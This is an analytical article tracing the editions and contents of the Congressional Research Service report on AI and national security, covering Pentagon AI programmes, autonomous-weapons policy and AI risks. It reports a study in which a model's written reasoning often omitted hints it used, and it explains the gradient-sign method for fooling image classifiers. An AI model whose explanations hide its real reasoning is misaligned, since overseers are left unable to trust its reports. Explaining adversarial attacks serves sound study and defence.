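# The CRS report "Artificial Intelligence and National Security" (R45178), 2018 to 2020

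## What is this report, who wrote it, and how was it revised?

"Artificial Intelligence and National Security" (R45178) is a background report on military uses of artificial intelligence (AI). The Congressional Research Service (CRS) wrote it for the US Congress in April 2018 and revised it under the same number until November 2020. The report is a little under forty pages long and covers what the US Department of Defense (DOD, also called the Department of War since September 2025) was doing with AI and the obstacles it faced. It also covers China and Russia, the ways the technology might fail, and the decisions open to Congress.

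The Congressional Research Service (CRS) is the research staff of Congress and sits within the Library of Congress. The notice at the end of its papers, for example in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes CRS as "nonpartisan shared staff" for committees and members. Its analysts work for both Republicans and Democrats, and an analyst who told them how to vote would soon be useful to only one party. CRS analysts therefore lay out options without recommending any. They often write "Congress may consider" or "some analysts contend", usually followed by what "others" think. R45178 reports arguments that people have made, and CRS does not necessarily agree with them.

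For most of its history, CRS gave its reports only to Congress, and outsiders relied on leaked or forwarded copies. In March 2018, Congress passed a government spending law, P.L. 115-141, that required CRS to publish them, and CRS opened a public website that September. The first edition of R45178 came out after the law passed but before the website opened.

### Authors and editions

Daniel Hoadley, a US Air Force Fellow at CRS, and Nathan Lucas, a research manager there, wrote that first edition of *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, dated April 26, 2018. The library cataloguers describe the report as "updated irregularly" and note that its CRS web page gives access to every version since 2018.

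By January 30, 2019, Hoadley and Lucas were no longer listed as authors. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019) lists only Kelley Sayler, an analyst in advanced technology and global security. An acknowledgment credits Hoadley with the original text but doesn't mention Lucas. The next edition, Sayler's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019), dated November 21, also names only Sayler on its title page. The change of names has caused some confusion in citations. The reference list of *Neuro-Symbolic AI for Military Applications* (2024) has one entry under Sayler and another under Lucas, as if these were two works.

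Two more editions followed in 2020. CRS released the earlier one on either August 19 or August 26, judging by *Congress Needs to Keep Up with AI*, an article by the journalist Walter Pincus in The Cipher Brief. Pincus wrote that the report had come out "last Wednesday" and that the AlphaDogfight Trials had taken place the previous week. Those trials, a simulated air combat contest run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, ended on August 20.

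The edition Pincus used was certainly separate from those of November 2019 and November 2020. Pincus took from it a spending figure for fiscal year 2021 that is missing from the November 2019 text. Pincus also quoted a summary sentence in which "the Department of Defense (DOD) and other nations" are developing AI, which mistakenly treats the department as a nation. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2020), dated November 10, has "the United States and other nations" instead. A government catalogue also lists Slayer (2020), *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, with Sayler's name misspelt and the older wording. That record gives no day and may be a late entry for the 2019 edition.

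CRS numbers its versions, and the November 2020 version is apparently the tenth, so there were probably smaller revisions between these dates.

| Edition | Credited authors | Latest figure for Pentagon spending on AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 26, 2018 | Hoadley and Lucas | just over $600 million (fiscal year 2016) |
| January 30, 2019 | Sayler, with Hoadley as original writer | over $800 million (fiscal year 2017) |
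| November 21, 2019 | Sayler, with Hoadley as original writer | $927 million (fiscal year 2020) |
| August 2020 | presumably the same | $2.5 billion (fiscal year 2021) |
| November 10, 2020 | Sayler, with Hoadley as original writer | $2.5 billion (fiscal year 2021) |

### What counts as AI

The spending column appears to show fast growth, though how reliable it is depends on what Hoadley and Lucas counted as AI, and they acknowledged from the start that there is no agreed definition. They included a table of four textbook definitions, sorted by whether a system thinks or acts, and whether it does so like a human or rationally. They also quoted a definition from two bills then before Congress.

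Much of the bills' wording soon became law. Section 238 of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2019, the yearly law that sets defence policy, has a five-part definition, which Sayler reproduced from January 2019 on. For the purposes of that section, AI includes:

1. a system that performs tasks in varying and unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight, or that learns from experience and improves when it gets data;
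2. a system, in software, hardware or some other form, that solves tasks calling for human-like perception, cognition, planning, learning, communication or physical action;
3. a system designed to think or act like a human, such as a cognitive architecture or a neural network;
4. a set of techniques, machine learning among them, for approximating a cognitive task;
5. a system designed to act rationally, such as a software agent or robot that achieves goals by perceiving, planning, reasoning, learning, communicating, deciding and acting.

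This is more a collection of definitions than a choice among them. The third and fifth parts roughly restate entries in the textbook table, and the second half of the first part would cover an ordinary spam filter.

Congress seems to have seen the list as a stopgap, because the same section told the Secretary of Defense to produce a definition by August 13, 2019. The Secretary missed the deadline, and in November 2019 Sayler wrote that no official US government definition "yet exists". A new footnote cited criticism of the Section 238 wording by the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon. The board preferred to define AI as information processing techniques and technologies for performing a goal-oriented task, and the means to reason in pursuit of that task. A year later, the report still contained the same sentence about the August 2019 deadline.

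For working purposes the authors used a simpler vocabulary. Narrow AI means algorithms for specific problems, such as game playing or image recognition, and every edition places all existing systems in this class. General AI means systems with human-level intelligence across a broad range of tasks. The main route to Narrow AI is machine learning, in which statistical algorithms work out their own procedures from large sets of training data. The authors traced the boom since about 2010 to more data, better machine learning methods and faster computers. (Sayler did move the birth of the field, from 1956 in the first two editions to the 1940s in the later ones.)

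They then picked out three traits of AI that matter to a defence ministry. AI can go into almost anything; Hoadley and Lucas called it "omni-use", a word that Sayler cut. It is also dual-use, meaning that it has both civil and military applications. For example, an algorithm that finds cats in YouTube videos can learn to find terrorist activity in drone footage. Finally, it is "transparent", which here means, confusingly, that a buyer may not notice it is there. The Pentagon buys an algorithm as part of a larger system, so there is no separate object to count.

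In the January 2019 edition of the report, Sayler explained that DOD's funding tables have no separate line for AI, so AI funding is included in broadly titled research lines and larger weapons programmes. Sayler added that a dedicated line might only give "a false precision", because it is hard to separate the cost of AI from the rest of a programme's cost.

The figures in the table support this. The early ones are contract spending as counted by Govini, a data firm. The later ones come from the Pentagon's budget requests, and the $2.5 billion includes autonomy. Pincus presented the change from $600 million to $2.5 billion as growth over five years, as Sayler had done, but some of that growth must come from counting different things. Estimates for a single year could differ just as much. The blog Acquisition Talk, in *CRS report on artificial intelligence China and acquisition* (2019), cited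 a Bloomberg estimate of just over $4 billion for AI in the fiscal 2020 request, while Sayler's figure for that year was $927 million.

### What changed in the structure

Most of the report's restructuring happened between April 2018 and January 2019. Later revisions mainly added new numbers and events, and the November 2020 version has the same headings as the November 2019 version.

Hoadley and Lucas wrote a chapter called "AI Acquisitions Challenges", about the Pentagon's trouble in buying AI from commercial companies. Sayler renamed it "Military AI Integration Challenges" and divided it into technology, process, personnel and culture, keeping much of the old text under the new headings. The personnel part was new and covers the difficulty of hiring AI specialists on government pay. Sayler also added a section on "deep fakes", realistic forgeries of photographs, audio and video, which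 the 2018 version had mentioned only in passing as something Russia might be researching.

The tone became more careful. A chapter on "AI's Impact on Combat" became one on its "Potential Impact", and the description of AI changed from "unpredictable" in the first summary to "may also be unpredictable" in the second. Sayler also corrected factual errors, including some about US policy on autonomous weapons, savings in Army logistics and the size of China's planned funding.

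Two aids to thinking about autonomy disappeared. Both are in the web copy of the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2018). One was a chart with three columns:

- **Human in the loop:** the machine stops after each task and waits for approval.
- **Human on the loop:** the machine carries on until its supervisor steps in.
- **Human out of the loop:** the operator neither supervises the machine nor has any means of intervening.

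Hoadley and Lucas adapted the chart from Directive 3000.09, the DOD policy on autonomy in weapon systems, but it fits the directive badly. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This includes weapons that an operator can still stop, so human-supervised weapons are a type of autonomous weapon, not a separate class. Sayler added the directive's definition of human-supervised weapons to the glossary in the same edition from which the chart was removed. The report contains no explanation for the removal, but the chart's poor fit with the directive would be a good reason.

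The revised report also omits a ten-level scale that came from academic work on automation. At level 1 the computer gives no help, and at level 10 it decides everything. The middle levels are the most useful. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves; at level 6 the human has a limited time to veto; at level 7 the computer acts first and informs the human afterwards. Sayler's glossary follows Pentagon policy more closely but, unlike the scale, doesn't address how long a person gets to object.

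### The sources behind "some analysts"

The footnotes cite government documents, congressional testimony, think-tank studies, consultants' estimates and the defence press. They also cite interviews that CRS staff held in October 2017 with officials at the Pentagon's research office, the intelligence agencies' research arm IARPA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. These appear as "CRS discussions", which readers cannot check.

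More troubling, the report sometimes attributes a view to a group when its source is only one or two people. In the first edition's chapter on issues for Congress, five of the twenty footnotes cite Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, three times alone and twice with another person. The text attributes the views in these notes to "some analysts", "some critics", "one expert", "some experts" and "many analysts". Scharre was a sensible person to ask, but a member of Congress who read the chapter without its notes would have thought the views came from many more people. The same chapter describes the lack of an independent body for AI safety standards as perhaps the most immediate policy concern "among AI analysts", based on one CRS discussion with one official.

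In the November 2020 edition, six of the first seventeen footnotes still cite sources from 2017. One is a May 2017 news story, used to support a statement that the military "is already integrating" AI into combat. The chart of Chinese investment in US companies also still ends at 2017.

Revising the report introduced at least one citation error. Every edition includes a statement that experts expect General AI to be "many decades" away. Its source was originally a White House report of October 2016, cited as "Ibid." because the preceding footnote gave the full reference. The November 2020 edition has a new footnote between the two, citing an April 2020 guide to AI for non-technical managers by Greg Allen of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. The "Ibid." now refers to Allen's guide, so the 2016 forecast appears to date from 2020.

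### Reception and successors

People who wrote about the report mostly relayed its contents. Steven Aftergood, who for years posted CRS reports on the website of the Federation of American Scientists, announced the first edition in *Pentagon Pursues Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which summarized it briefly without evaluating it. Acquisition Talk called the report "excellent" in August 2019 and reprinted part of it. That December, in *Artificial Intelligence and National Security, and More from CRS* (2019), Aftergood highlighted the missed deadline for a definition, which was newsworthy and easy to overlook in the text. Pincus based a column on the August 2020 edition and doubted that Congress or the White House would move quickly on autonomous weapons. None of these writers checked the report's judgements against other evidence.

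The latest known edition is dated November 10, 2020. CRS seems to have let the report lapse without announcing it. The defence section of the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a selected list of its papers on AI, omits R45178, as does the February 2025 list. The latest list, the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), updated on November 20, also omits it from the twelve items under defence and national security. The lists are selective, so an omission is not a formal withdrawal, but three in a row are hard to explain for a report with "Artificial Intelligence" in its title unless CRS had let it lapse.

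Sayler alone wrote six of the twelve, including short papers on US policy on lethal autonomous weapons, international discussions of such weapons, the reorganisation of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, and the dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over autonomous weapons. Other analysts cover the AI provisions of the fiscal 2026 NDAA, the effect of AI on the size of the armed forces, and the removal of Chinese AI models from federal agencies. The only full-length report of the twelve is Sayler's "Emerging Military Technologies" (R46458), which covers AI alongside hypersonic missiles, directed-energy weapons and other new technologies.

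## What military uses did it describe, and what did it say held the Pentagon back?

Hoadley and Lucas grouped military uses of AI by task, from sifting through intelligence to steering vehicles, and Sayler mostly kept their order. Most of the uses they described were still in research or trials. The main exception was Project Maven, which had a prototype working in combat by December 2017.

### Intelligence and logistics

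Drones record more video than analysts can watch. DOD launched Project Maven in April 2017 to find hostile activity in that footage with computer vision, so that analysts could spend their time making decisions instead of watching video. In April 2018, the Congressional Research Service reported that the team had put its tools into 10 sites and planned to reach 30 by mid-2018. Sayler cut both numbers from the next edition, and the passage never included a figure for the software's accuracy.

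The report described two Army logistics projects that used IBM's Watson, the software that beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. In the first, Watson used data from 17 sensors on each Stryker, an armoured vehicle, to work out a maintenance schedule for each vehicle. The second began in September 2017 under a $135 million contract. Watson was to analyze how the Army ships repair parts and find the fastest and cheapest way to deliver them.

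Hoadley and Lucas wrote that the Army believed the Watson shipping system could save up to $100 million a year after analysing just 10% of shipping requests. In January 2019 the Congressional Research Service replaced that sentence, as a marked-up comparison of the two texts shows. It now wrote that human analysts were already saving the Army around $100 million a year by checking 10% of requests, and that Watson would make it possible to check all of them.

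The revised report described savings that human analysts had already made instead of forecasting Watson's, and it no longer gave a figure for Watson. Watson's savings might be "even greater", as Sayler suggested, but multiplying the analysts' $100 million by ten would overstate them if the analysts had started with the shipments where they expected to save most. By November 2019 Sayler had also toned down the opening of the section, changing "a promising future" for AI in logistics to "future utility".

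### Cyber operations and forgeries

Ordinary security software looks for code that matches known malicious code, so a hacker can get past it by changing a small part of the malicious code. AI tools can learn the usual pattern of activity on a network and flag departures from it, so they may detect an attack nobody has seen before.

The report's most prominent example was the Cyber Grand Challenge, which DARPA held in 2016. Seven computers on an isolated network ran custom-built software with flaws that imitated real ones. Each team's program had to find and patch the flaws in its own software while attacking the other teams' software, all without human help. The programs fixed bugs in seconds, which Hoadley and Lucas compared with the several months that conventional methods typically take. The comparison overstates the programs' advantage, because bugs are easier to find in software built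 for a contest than in a working military network. In January 2019, Sayler cut the description of the set-up but kept the comparison, so later readers had less reason to doubt it.

In the new section on deep fakes, Sayler warned that an adversary could use forged video or audio to plant false news, erode public trust or blackmail diplomats. DARPA's Media Forensics project had produced some early detection tools, but a forger can train a system against the detector until its forgeries pass. The November 2020 edition adds a second DARPA project, SemaFor, which aimed to work out where a fake came from and whether it was malicious.

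### Command, vehicles and swarms

Commanders receive information from many sensors in different formats, and some of it is redundant or contradictory. The military wanted AI to merge these feeds into one display of friendly and enemy forces, called a "common operating picture", and to resolve the discrepancies automatically. In 2018 this was an Air Force project at the concept stage. By November 2020 the report described Joint All Domain Command and Control, a plan for all the services in which any sensor could eventually pass data to any weapon. AI might later offer commanders a menu of possible actions. Sayler had by then added the word "theoretically" to the description of the merged display, which was still in development.

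The vehicle projects had got as far as physical tests:

- **Loyal Wingman** paired an uncrewed older fighter with a crewed F-35 or F-22. In an Air Force test the older aircraft, an F-16, reacted to weather and obstacles that nobody had programmed in advance. Later versions might jam enemy electronics or carry extra weapons.
- **Sea Hunter** was DARPA's prototype of an uncrewed ship that could hunt submarines for months. Analysts put its running cost at about $20,000 a day, against $700,000 for a destroyer. (A destroyer does a great deal besides following submarines, so the saving applies only to that one job.)
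- **The Navy's five boats** patrolled a four-by-four-mile patch of the Chesapeake Bay together in 2016 and intercepted an "intruder" vessel.

The boats were a small swarm, a group of vehicles that sense their surroundings, communicate with others nearby and cooperate on a task without a central controller. DOD had also tested a swarm of 103 micro-drones dropped from the air.

Some of the systems in this chapter were not autonomous. The Marine Corps' equipment carrier, for example, worked by remote control, and autonomy was planned for later models. Hoadley and Lucas had warned that the services' autonomous vehicles were at least a decade from fielding. Sayler removed that sentence and did not replace it with another general estimate.

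### From no AI centre to the Super Intelligence Office

In April 2018 DOD had no central office for AI. The Defense Innovation Board had recommended one in 2016, but Hoadley and Lucas noted that the department had not acted on this. The Pentagon's research and engineering office kept "loose oversight" of the services' AI projects. It considered their separate approaches a strength for the time being, even with some duplicated work.

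This account was out of date within about two months. On June 27, 2018, Deputy Secretary of Defense Patrick Shanahan issued a memo establishing the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), and the January 2019 edition lists its budget as $1.75 billion over six years. Other parts of DOD had to coordinate with the JAIC on any planned AI project costing more than $15 million a year. The services could run smaller projects much as before, and DOD expected to raise the threshold over time.

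The JAIC also oversaw projects called National Mission Initiatives. Both 2019 editions describe Maven as moving into the JAIC as the first of these. In November 2020, Sayler named predictive maintenance and disaster relief as the first two and dropped the sentence about Maven's move. Most of Maven went to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency instead a few years later.

The JAIC started with disaster relief, which was uncontroversial, but soon moved on. Nand Mulchandani, its acting director for part of 2020, said it had shifted its focus to joint warfighting. That May it awarded the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton an $800 million contract to "bring AI to the battlefield", a sum equal to almost half of the six-year budget. By November the JAIC had a new director, Lieutenant General Michael Groen, and had changed its emphasis again. It would now concentrate on databases and software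 tools for the rest of the department, including the Joint Common Foundation, a shared development platform that offered help with testing, contracting and training.

In 2022 DOD merged the JAIC with its data and digital-service teams to form the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", and on November 13 Newsroom America carried a department notice that the CDAO had become the Super Intelligence Office. Its existing programmes continue.

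Outsiders can now see less of how the office works. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the office's redesigned website named only two officials and that Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who was running Maven. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, also examined the Pentagon office that has overseen the responsible use of AI since 2022. That oversight office had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

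Maven itself has outgrown the report's description of it. The current version, the Maven Smart System from the data company Palantir, sits under the Super Intelligence Office. It merges intelligence and other data for commanders and speeds up targeting, so it does much of what Sayler had filed separately under command and control. Its use has spread quickly:

| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| May 2024 | Palantir wins a five-year contract to extend Maven to thousands of users at five combatant commands |
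| 2025 | DOD raises the contract ceiling to more than $1 billion |
| January 2026 | About 50,000 users |
| March 2026 | Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg orders that Maven become a formal "program of record" by the end of the fiscal year |
| September 2026 | More than 100,000 users |

Albon (2024) reported the contract in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*, and Harper (2026) reported the later steps in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. The official who gave the user numbers linked the jump to the war with Iran. A count of users doesn't measure how much they rely on a system, but the Pentagon's AI chief said in Croxton (2026), *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, that Maven has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data.

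### What held the Pentagon back

In every edition, the basic difficulty was that companies had replaced government as the main developers of the technology. Nuclear technology, GPS and the internet began in government programmes and later spread beyond them, but with AI, DOD had to adapt products that companies had made for other customers.

Some products needed little adapting. A program that predicts engine faults in airliners can do the same for military aircraft with modest changes to the data. A self-driving car is harder to adapt because it relies on detailed maps, steady GPS and traffic reports from other vehicles, while an army vehicle may have to cross rough ground with poor maps and a jammed GPS signal.

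According to the report, DOD took an average of 91 months, more than seven and a half years, to get from its first analysis of the alternatives to a system with an initial operational capability, while commercial firms delivered software in six to nine months. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, since a company's first release is not a fielded military system. The 91-month figure may also predate 2017. Sayler attributed it to a "2017 internal study", but the footnote cites page 189 of a study that Andrew Ilachinski of the research organisation CNA published in January 2017.

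The report also gives Maven as an example of the Pentagon moving quickly. The project launched in April 2017 and its team had a prototype in combat that December, about eight months later, which is within the range for commercial development. Critics said DOD would have to repeat this at scale. In January 2020 the department issued an interim policy meant to let programmes deliver software continuously, and Sayler added it to the report's last edition.

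A 2017 GAO study surveyed 12 companies that had chosen not to do business with DOD, and all 12 cited the complexity of defence buying as a reason. The study is good evidence about what deters such companies, but it can't show how many of them there are. Companies also feared for their intellectual property, because DOD was pressing for unlimited rights to technical data and software.

Hiring was a problem too. DOD and its contractors offered much lower salaries and research budgets than commercial companies, and many technology workers thought they could change more from outside government. Former Deputy Secretary Robert Work proposed an "AI Training Corps", in which DOD would pay for members' technical education in return for two days of training a month and two weeks of exercises a year.

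Sayler also described resistance inside the military. "Members of Project Maven" had found that people disliked the disruption when they couldn't see an immediate benefit, and "some analysts" expected the services to reject AI that threatened their favourite hardware. Each claim rests on a CRS conversation with one person, Major Colin Carroll for the first and Paul Scharre for the second.

Eight years after the report first appeared, officials still complain about how the military buys technology. In June 2026 Trump directed the military to adopt AI faster (Weaver, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, 2026). In September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, meant to address an acquisition system that lags behind the technology (Oliverio, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, 2026). The command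 is still taking shape, and guidance issued two months later set near-term deadlines for it (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). Computing power has also become a constraint. At the conference Harper covered, a senior official said that DOD cannot train models on classified data in commercial data centres and wants Congress to fund government-owned ones.

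### Companies and the Pentagon

In a survey published in July 2017 by the Center for a New American Security, nearly 80% of the leaders surveyed at several top Silicon Valley companies rated the technology industry's relationship with DOD as poor or very poor. The best-known dispute came in May 2018, when Google employees persuaded the company to withdraw from Maven. Sayler wrote that they had also persuaded it to "refrain from further collaboration with DOD", but this was too strong, because within weeks Google announced that it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training. For the opposing view, Sayler quoted Amazon's Jeff Bezos, who thought the country would be "in trouble" if big technology companies turned their backs on the Pentagon.

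Most of the industry has since moved towards Bezos's position. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. Palantir, whose software much of the military now uses, is due another $244 million through 2027 under a Pentagon memo, according to *Pentagon Memo Directs $244M Funding to Palantir Through 2027* (Jamison, 2026). Anthropic is the main exception. In early 2026 DOD labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to lift its limits on using its models for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic was already working with the Pentagon, so this dispute was about the terms of that work, whereas the 2018 one was about whether a company would work with the Pentagon at all.

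### Lethal autonomous weapons

The first and last editions contradict each other on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), the report's term for weapons that choose and attack targets on their own. In April 2018, Hoadley and Lucas wrote that DOD had delayed developing LAWS "indefinitely on moral grounds" and that its leaders continued to affirm "the prohibition". The November 2020 edition says that the US military has no LAWS in its inventory but that there are "no legal prohibitions" on developing them. Sayler made the change in January 2019, in the same revision as the logistics correction.

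Sayler was right. Directive 3000.09, which DOD first issued in 2012, sets up a procedure for approving autonomous weapons and does not ban them. In the version that Sayler described, it had three main requirements:

1. Every system must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".
2. Every system must pass a weapons review, and pass it again after any change to its operating state.
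3. Autonomous weapons, and a limited type of semi-autonomous weapon, also need senior approval twice, before development and before fielding. Three people had to agree: the Pentagon's head of policy, the country's most senior military officer, and an under secretary responsible for acquisition or research.

The Pentagon did not require senior approval for human-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases or vehicles and do not target people, or for systems that use non-lethal force, such as jamming, against equipment.

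These exemptions probably explain the first edition's mistake. Hoadley and Lucas presented them as what the directive "does allow", which implies that it forbids everything else, but other systems only need additional approval. General Paul Selva, then Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, also gave their reading some support when he told the Senate in 2017 that he favoured "keeping the restriction". Sayler cut that phrase but kept Selva's remark that it was unreasonable to put robots in charge of taking human life.

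Until November 2019, the report defined lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) as requiring computer vision and advanced machine learning. The Congressional Research Service then replaced this requirement with "sensor suites and computer algorithms". The new wording covers much simpler weapons and is closer to the Pentagon's directive, which defines such weapons by what they do without a human.

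DOD reissued the directive on January 25, 2023. It kept the "appropriate levels" wording and both rounds of senior approval, and added a requirement to follow the department's ethical principles for AI. A new working group advises officials on the reviews. The revision also widened the exemptions to cover supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and ships against attack by other equipment. Argument over the terms has continued. Tan (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and called for an update.

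International talks on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) have moved more slowly. Since 2014 the United States has discussed them with other members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts certain weapons. Sayler counted about 25 states in favour of a ban in 2019 and about 30 in November 2020, though the footnote for the higher number cites a list from April 2018. Others preferred regulations or a political declaration. The members decide by consensus, so a few states can block a treaty. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement before a review conference in 2026. That December, 152 states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on LAWS and four voted against. By the end of 2025 the talks had produced no binding rules.

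## What dangers did it see, and how far did it expect AI to change war?

Every edition of the report credits AI with four military advantages. Autonomous systems can take over work that is "dull, dangerous, or dirty", such as sweeping roads for bombs. They react much faster than people and can keep watch for much longer. They also let cheap equipment work in large numbers, so a swarm of small drones might overwhelm an F-35 fighter, and small countries or armed groups might gain power out of proportion to their size. Finally, AI could help analysts who have more data than they can look at. On this last point the Congressional Research Service cited a DOD source who said that each of the military's 11,000 drones records "more than three NFL seasons worth" of video a day. (This is impossible for a drone with one camera, since a single season then had 256 regular games of about three hours each.)

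The report describes three dangers: AI systems fail in unexpected ways, people can't see how the systems reach their answers, and enemies can steal or trick them.

### Brittleness

Unpredictability in AI is sometimes useful. In 2016 the AI company DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one with moves that surprised experts, and a military system might surprise an enemy in the same way. But AI systems are brittle, meaning they can fail abruptly when conditions differ from their training. Arati Prabhakar, a former director of DARPA, said that when AI is wrong, "it's wrong in ways that no human would ever be wrong". For example, one program captioned a picture of a baby with a toothbrush as a boy holding a baseball bat.

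AI systems can fail when they meet conditions their training data did not cover, which is a particular concern for a military that buys civilian software. The report's example is a system that learned to read from formal text such as Wikipedia and then could not interpret Twitter posts. It comes from a magazine article, Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* (2016), in which the Princeton computer scientist Sanjeev Arora used it to illustrate how such a network "can fail completely". Arora was not describing a particular system, but CRS presented his illustration as something that had happened. The example is also dated, because today's language models learn from huge amounts of informal text and read it easily, though the general problem remains.

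Brittleness gets worse with scale because many copies of one program can all make the same mistake at once, whereas tired sentries make different mistakes at different times. The report also warns of "technical debt", which here means fielding many systems that each carry little risk but become dangerous together because they interact. It says an arms race could make this worse, citing a remark that Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, made at a 2017 conference.

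### The panda that became a gibbon

The report's best-known example of failure is an image classifier that labelled a picture of a panda a gibbon after researchers added a pattern too faint for a person to notice. The Congressional Research Service wrongly called this pattern "random distortion" from the first edition through November 2020. The researchers had calculated it from the classifier.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, described the method. Take a classifier with internal settings θ, an image x and the correct label y. The cost J(θ, x, y) measures how wrong the classifier's answer is. During training, engineers adjust θ to bring the cost down. Goodfellow and colleagues left θ alone and adjusted the image to push the cost up. They calculated the gradient of the cost with respect to the image, which shows for each pixel value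 whether a slight increase would raise or lower the cost. They then moved every value by the same small amount, ε, in the direction that raised it:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here η is the added pattern, and "sign" keeps only the direction of each slope. The researchers set ε to 0.007, which corresponds to one of the 256 brightness steps in an 8-bit image. GoogLeNet, the classifier they attacked, had labelled the original image a panda with 57.7% confidence. It labelled the altered image a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, according to *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, and the pattern alone a nematode, a kind of worm, with 8.2% confidence.

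Such a small change can have this effect because an image contains so many values. In a simple linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, the pattern changes the total by ε × m × n, where ε is the size of the change to each input, m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. With 150,000 inputs and an average weight of 0.01, the total changes by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,000, or 10.5, which could easily reverse the answer. If the signs of the changes were random, their effects would mostly cancel out, and with weights of equal size the total would typically change by about 0.03, nearly 400 times less. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

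In a test on handwritten digits with a larger ε, a network misclassified 89.4% of images altered by the method. Training it on such images cut that error rate to 17.9%, while training it on images with random noise of the same size left the rate at 86.2%.

The mistake matters to a defence ministry because random noise would be a reliability problem that ordinary testing might reveal, while a calculated pattern requires an attacker. The panda example therefore belongs with the report's discussion of hostile exploitation, but the report puts it under "Predictability".

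The sentence that introduces the panda is also wrong that image recognition overtook people in 2010. The best program in that year's main image-recognition contest got more than a quarter of the pictures wrong, and programs' error rates fell below the human rate of about 5% only around 2015.

### Bias

The first edition mentioned bias only briefly, in a warning that cultural biases in training data might make American and enemy systems interact unpredictably. Sayler added a paragraph on bias in January 2019, with two civilian examples. Facial recognition programs showed racial bias because their training pictures lacked diversity, and some language programs had developed gender bias. One sentence in the paragraph covers the military implications, which it says could be significant, particularly if the bias goes unnoticed in systems with lethal effects. The report never explains whom such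 a system might wrongly identify, or how anyone would find out, and the paragraph was the same in November 2020.

### Explainability

The report states that the best-performing algorithms cannot explain their results. In its main example, researchers found that a program for identifying curtains looked for a bed instead of a window.

Nautilus describes the experiment in more detail. A team led from Virginia Tech asked a neural network questions about pictures, including whether there were drapes on a window. The network could process only a small patch of the picture at a time, so the team could record which patches it used. For the drapes question, it started at the bottom of the picture and stopped if it found a bed, apparently because windows with drapes in its training pictures were often in bedrooms. Its answers were about as accurate as those of the best humans, so its test scores did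 not reveal the shortcut.

CRS left out a more alarming case from the same article. A team in Pittsburgh trained several types of model to predict which pneumonia patients were at low enough risk to go home. Neural networks were the most accurate. But a less accurate model, whose rules people could read, recommended sending home patients who also had asthma, which is dangerous. The hospital had always put those patients in intensive care, where they did so well that asthma looked protective in the records. The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same thing, and a test on the hospital's records would have counted it as correct. Military records could mislead in the same way. They may show few ambushes on a road because convoys used it only with an escort.

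Opacity can lead commanders to trust AI too little or too much. Some may reject good advice because they can't check it. Dawn Meyerriecks of the CIA said, "Until AI can show me its homework, it's not a decision quality product." Others may accept bad advice because the system has usually been right and doesn't warn them when it faces a situation it can't handle. The Congressional Research Service illustrated overtrust with a Tesla that hit a parked fire engine in January 2018 with its autopilot on. Sayler was right to drop the example from the next edition. The report described the car as a Model 3 travelling at 65 miles per hour, but it was a Model S, and investigators later put the speed at about 31. The Patriot missile system, which the first edition mentioned only to show the value of quick reactions, would have been a better example. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries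 shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen, after crews relied on the system's mistaken identification.

Opacity also makes testing harder, since testers have no audit trail to show why a system passed. The first edition gave another reason, that "most AI systems" adjust their internal algorithm in response to new stimuli, so a tested system might later behave differently. This was wrong, because engineers usually fix a model's settings before release, and the model changes only when they update it. A fixed model can still surprise its users when it receives inputs that nobody tested. The claim was gone by January 2019 and did not return. Sayler also cut a sound point that came with it, that the military can't be expected to foresee every environment or enemy reaction.

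Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this is not always the reasoning they actually used. In a 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Anthropic researchers put hints about the answer into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned doing so only 25% of the time. An officer who read such an explanation could trust the system more without having better reason to.

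### Theft and trickery

Software is easier to steal than hardware. The report notes that a country with stolen plans for an F-35 would still need years to find the materials and learn to build one, while stolen code can be used immediately and costs nothing to copy. This is less true of the largest current models, which need expensive computers to run, though a thief still avoids the cost of training them.

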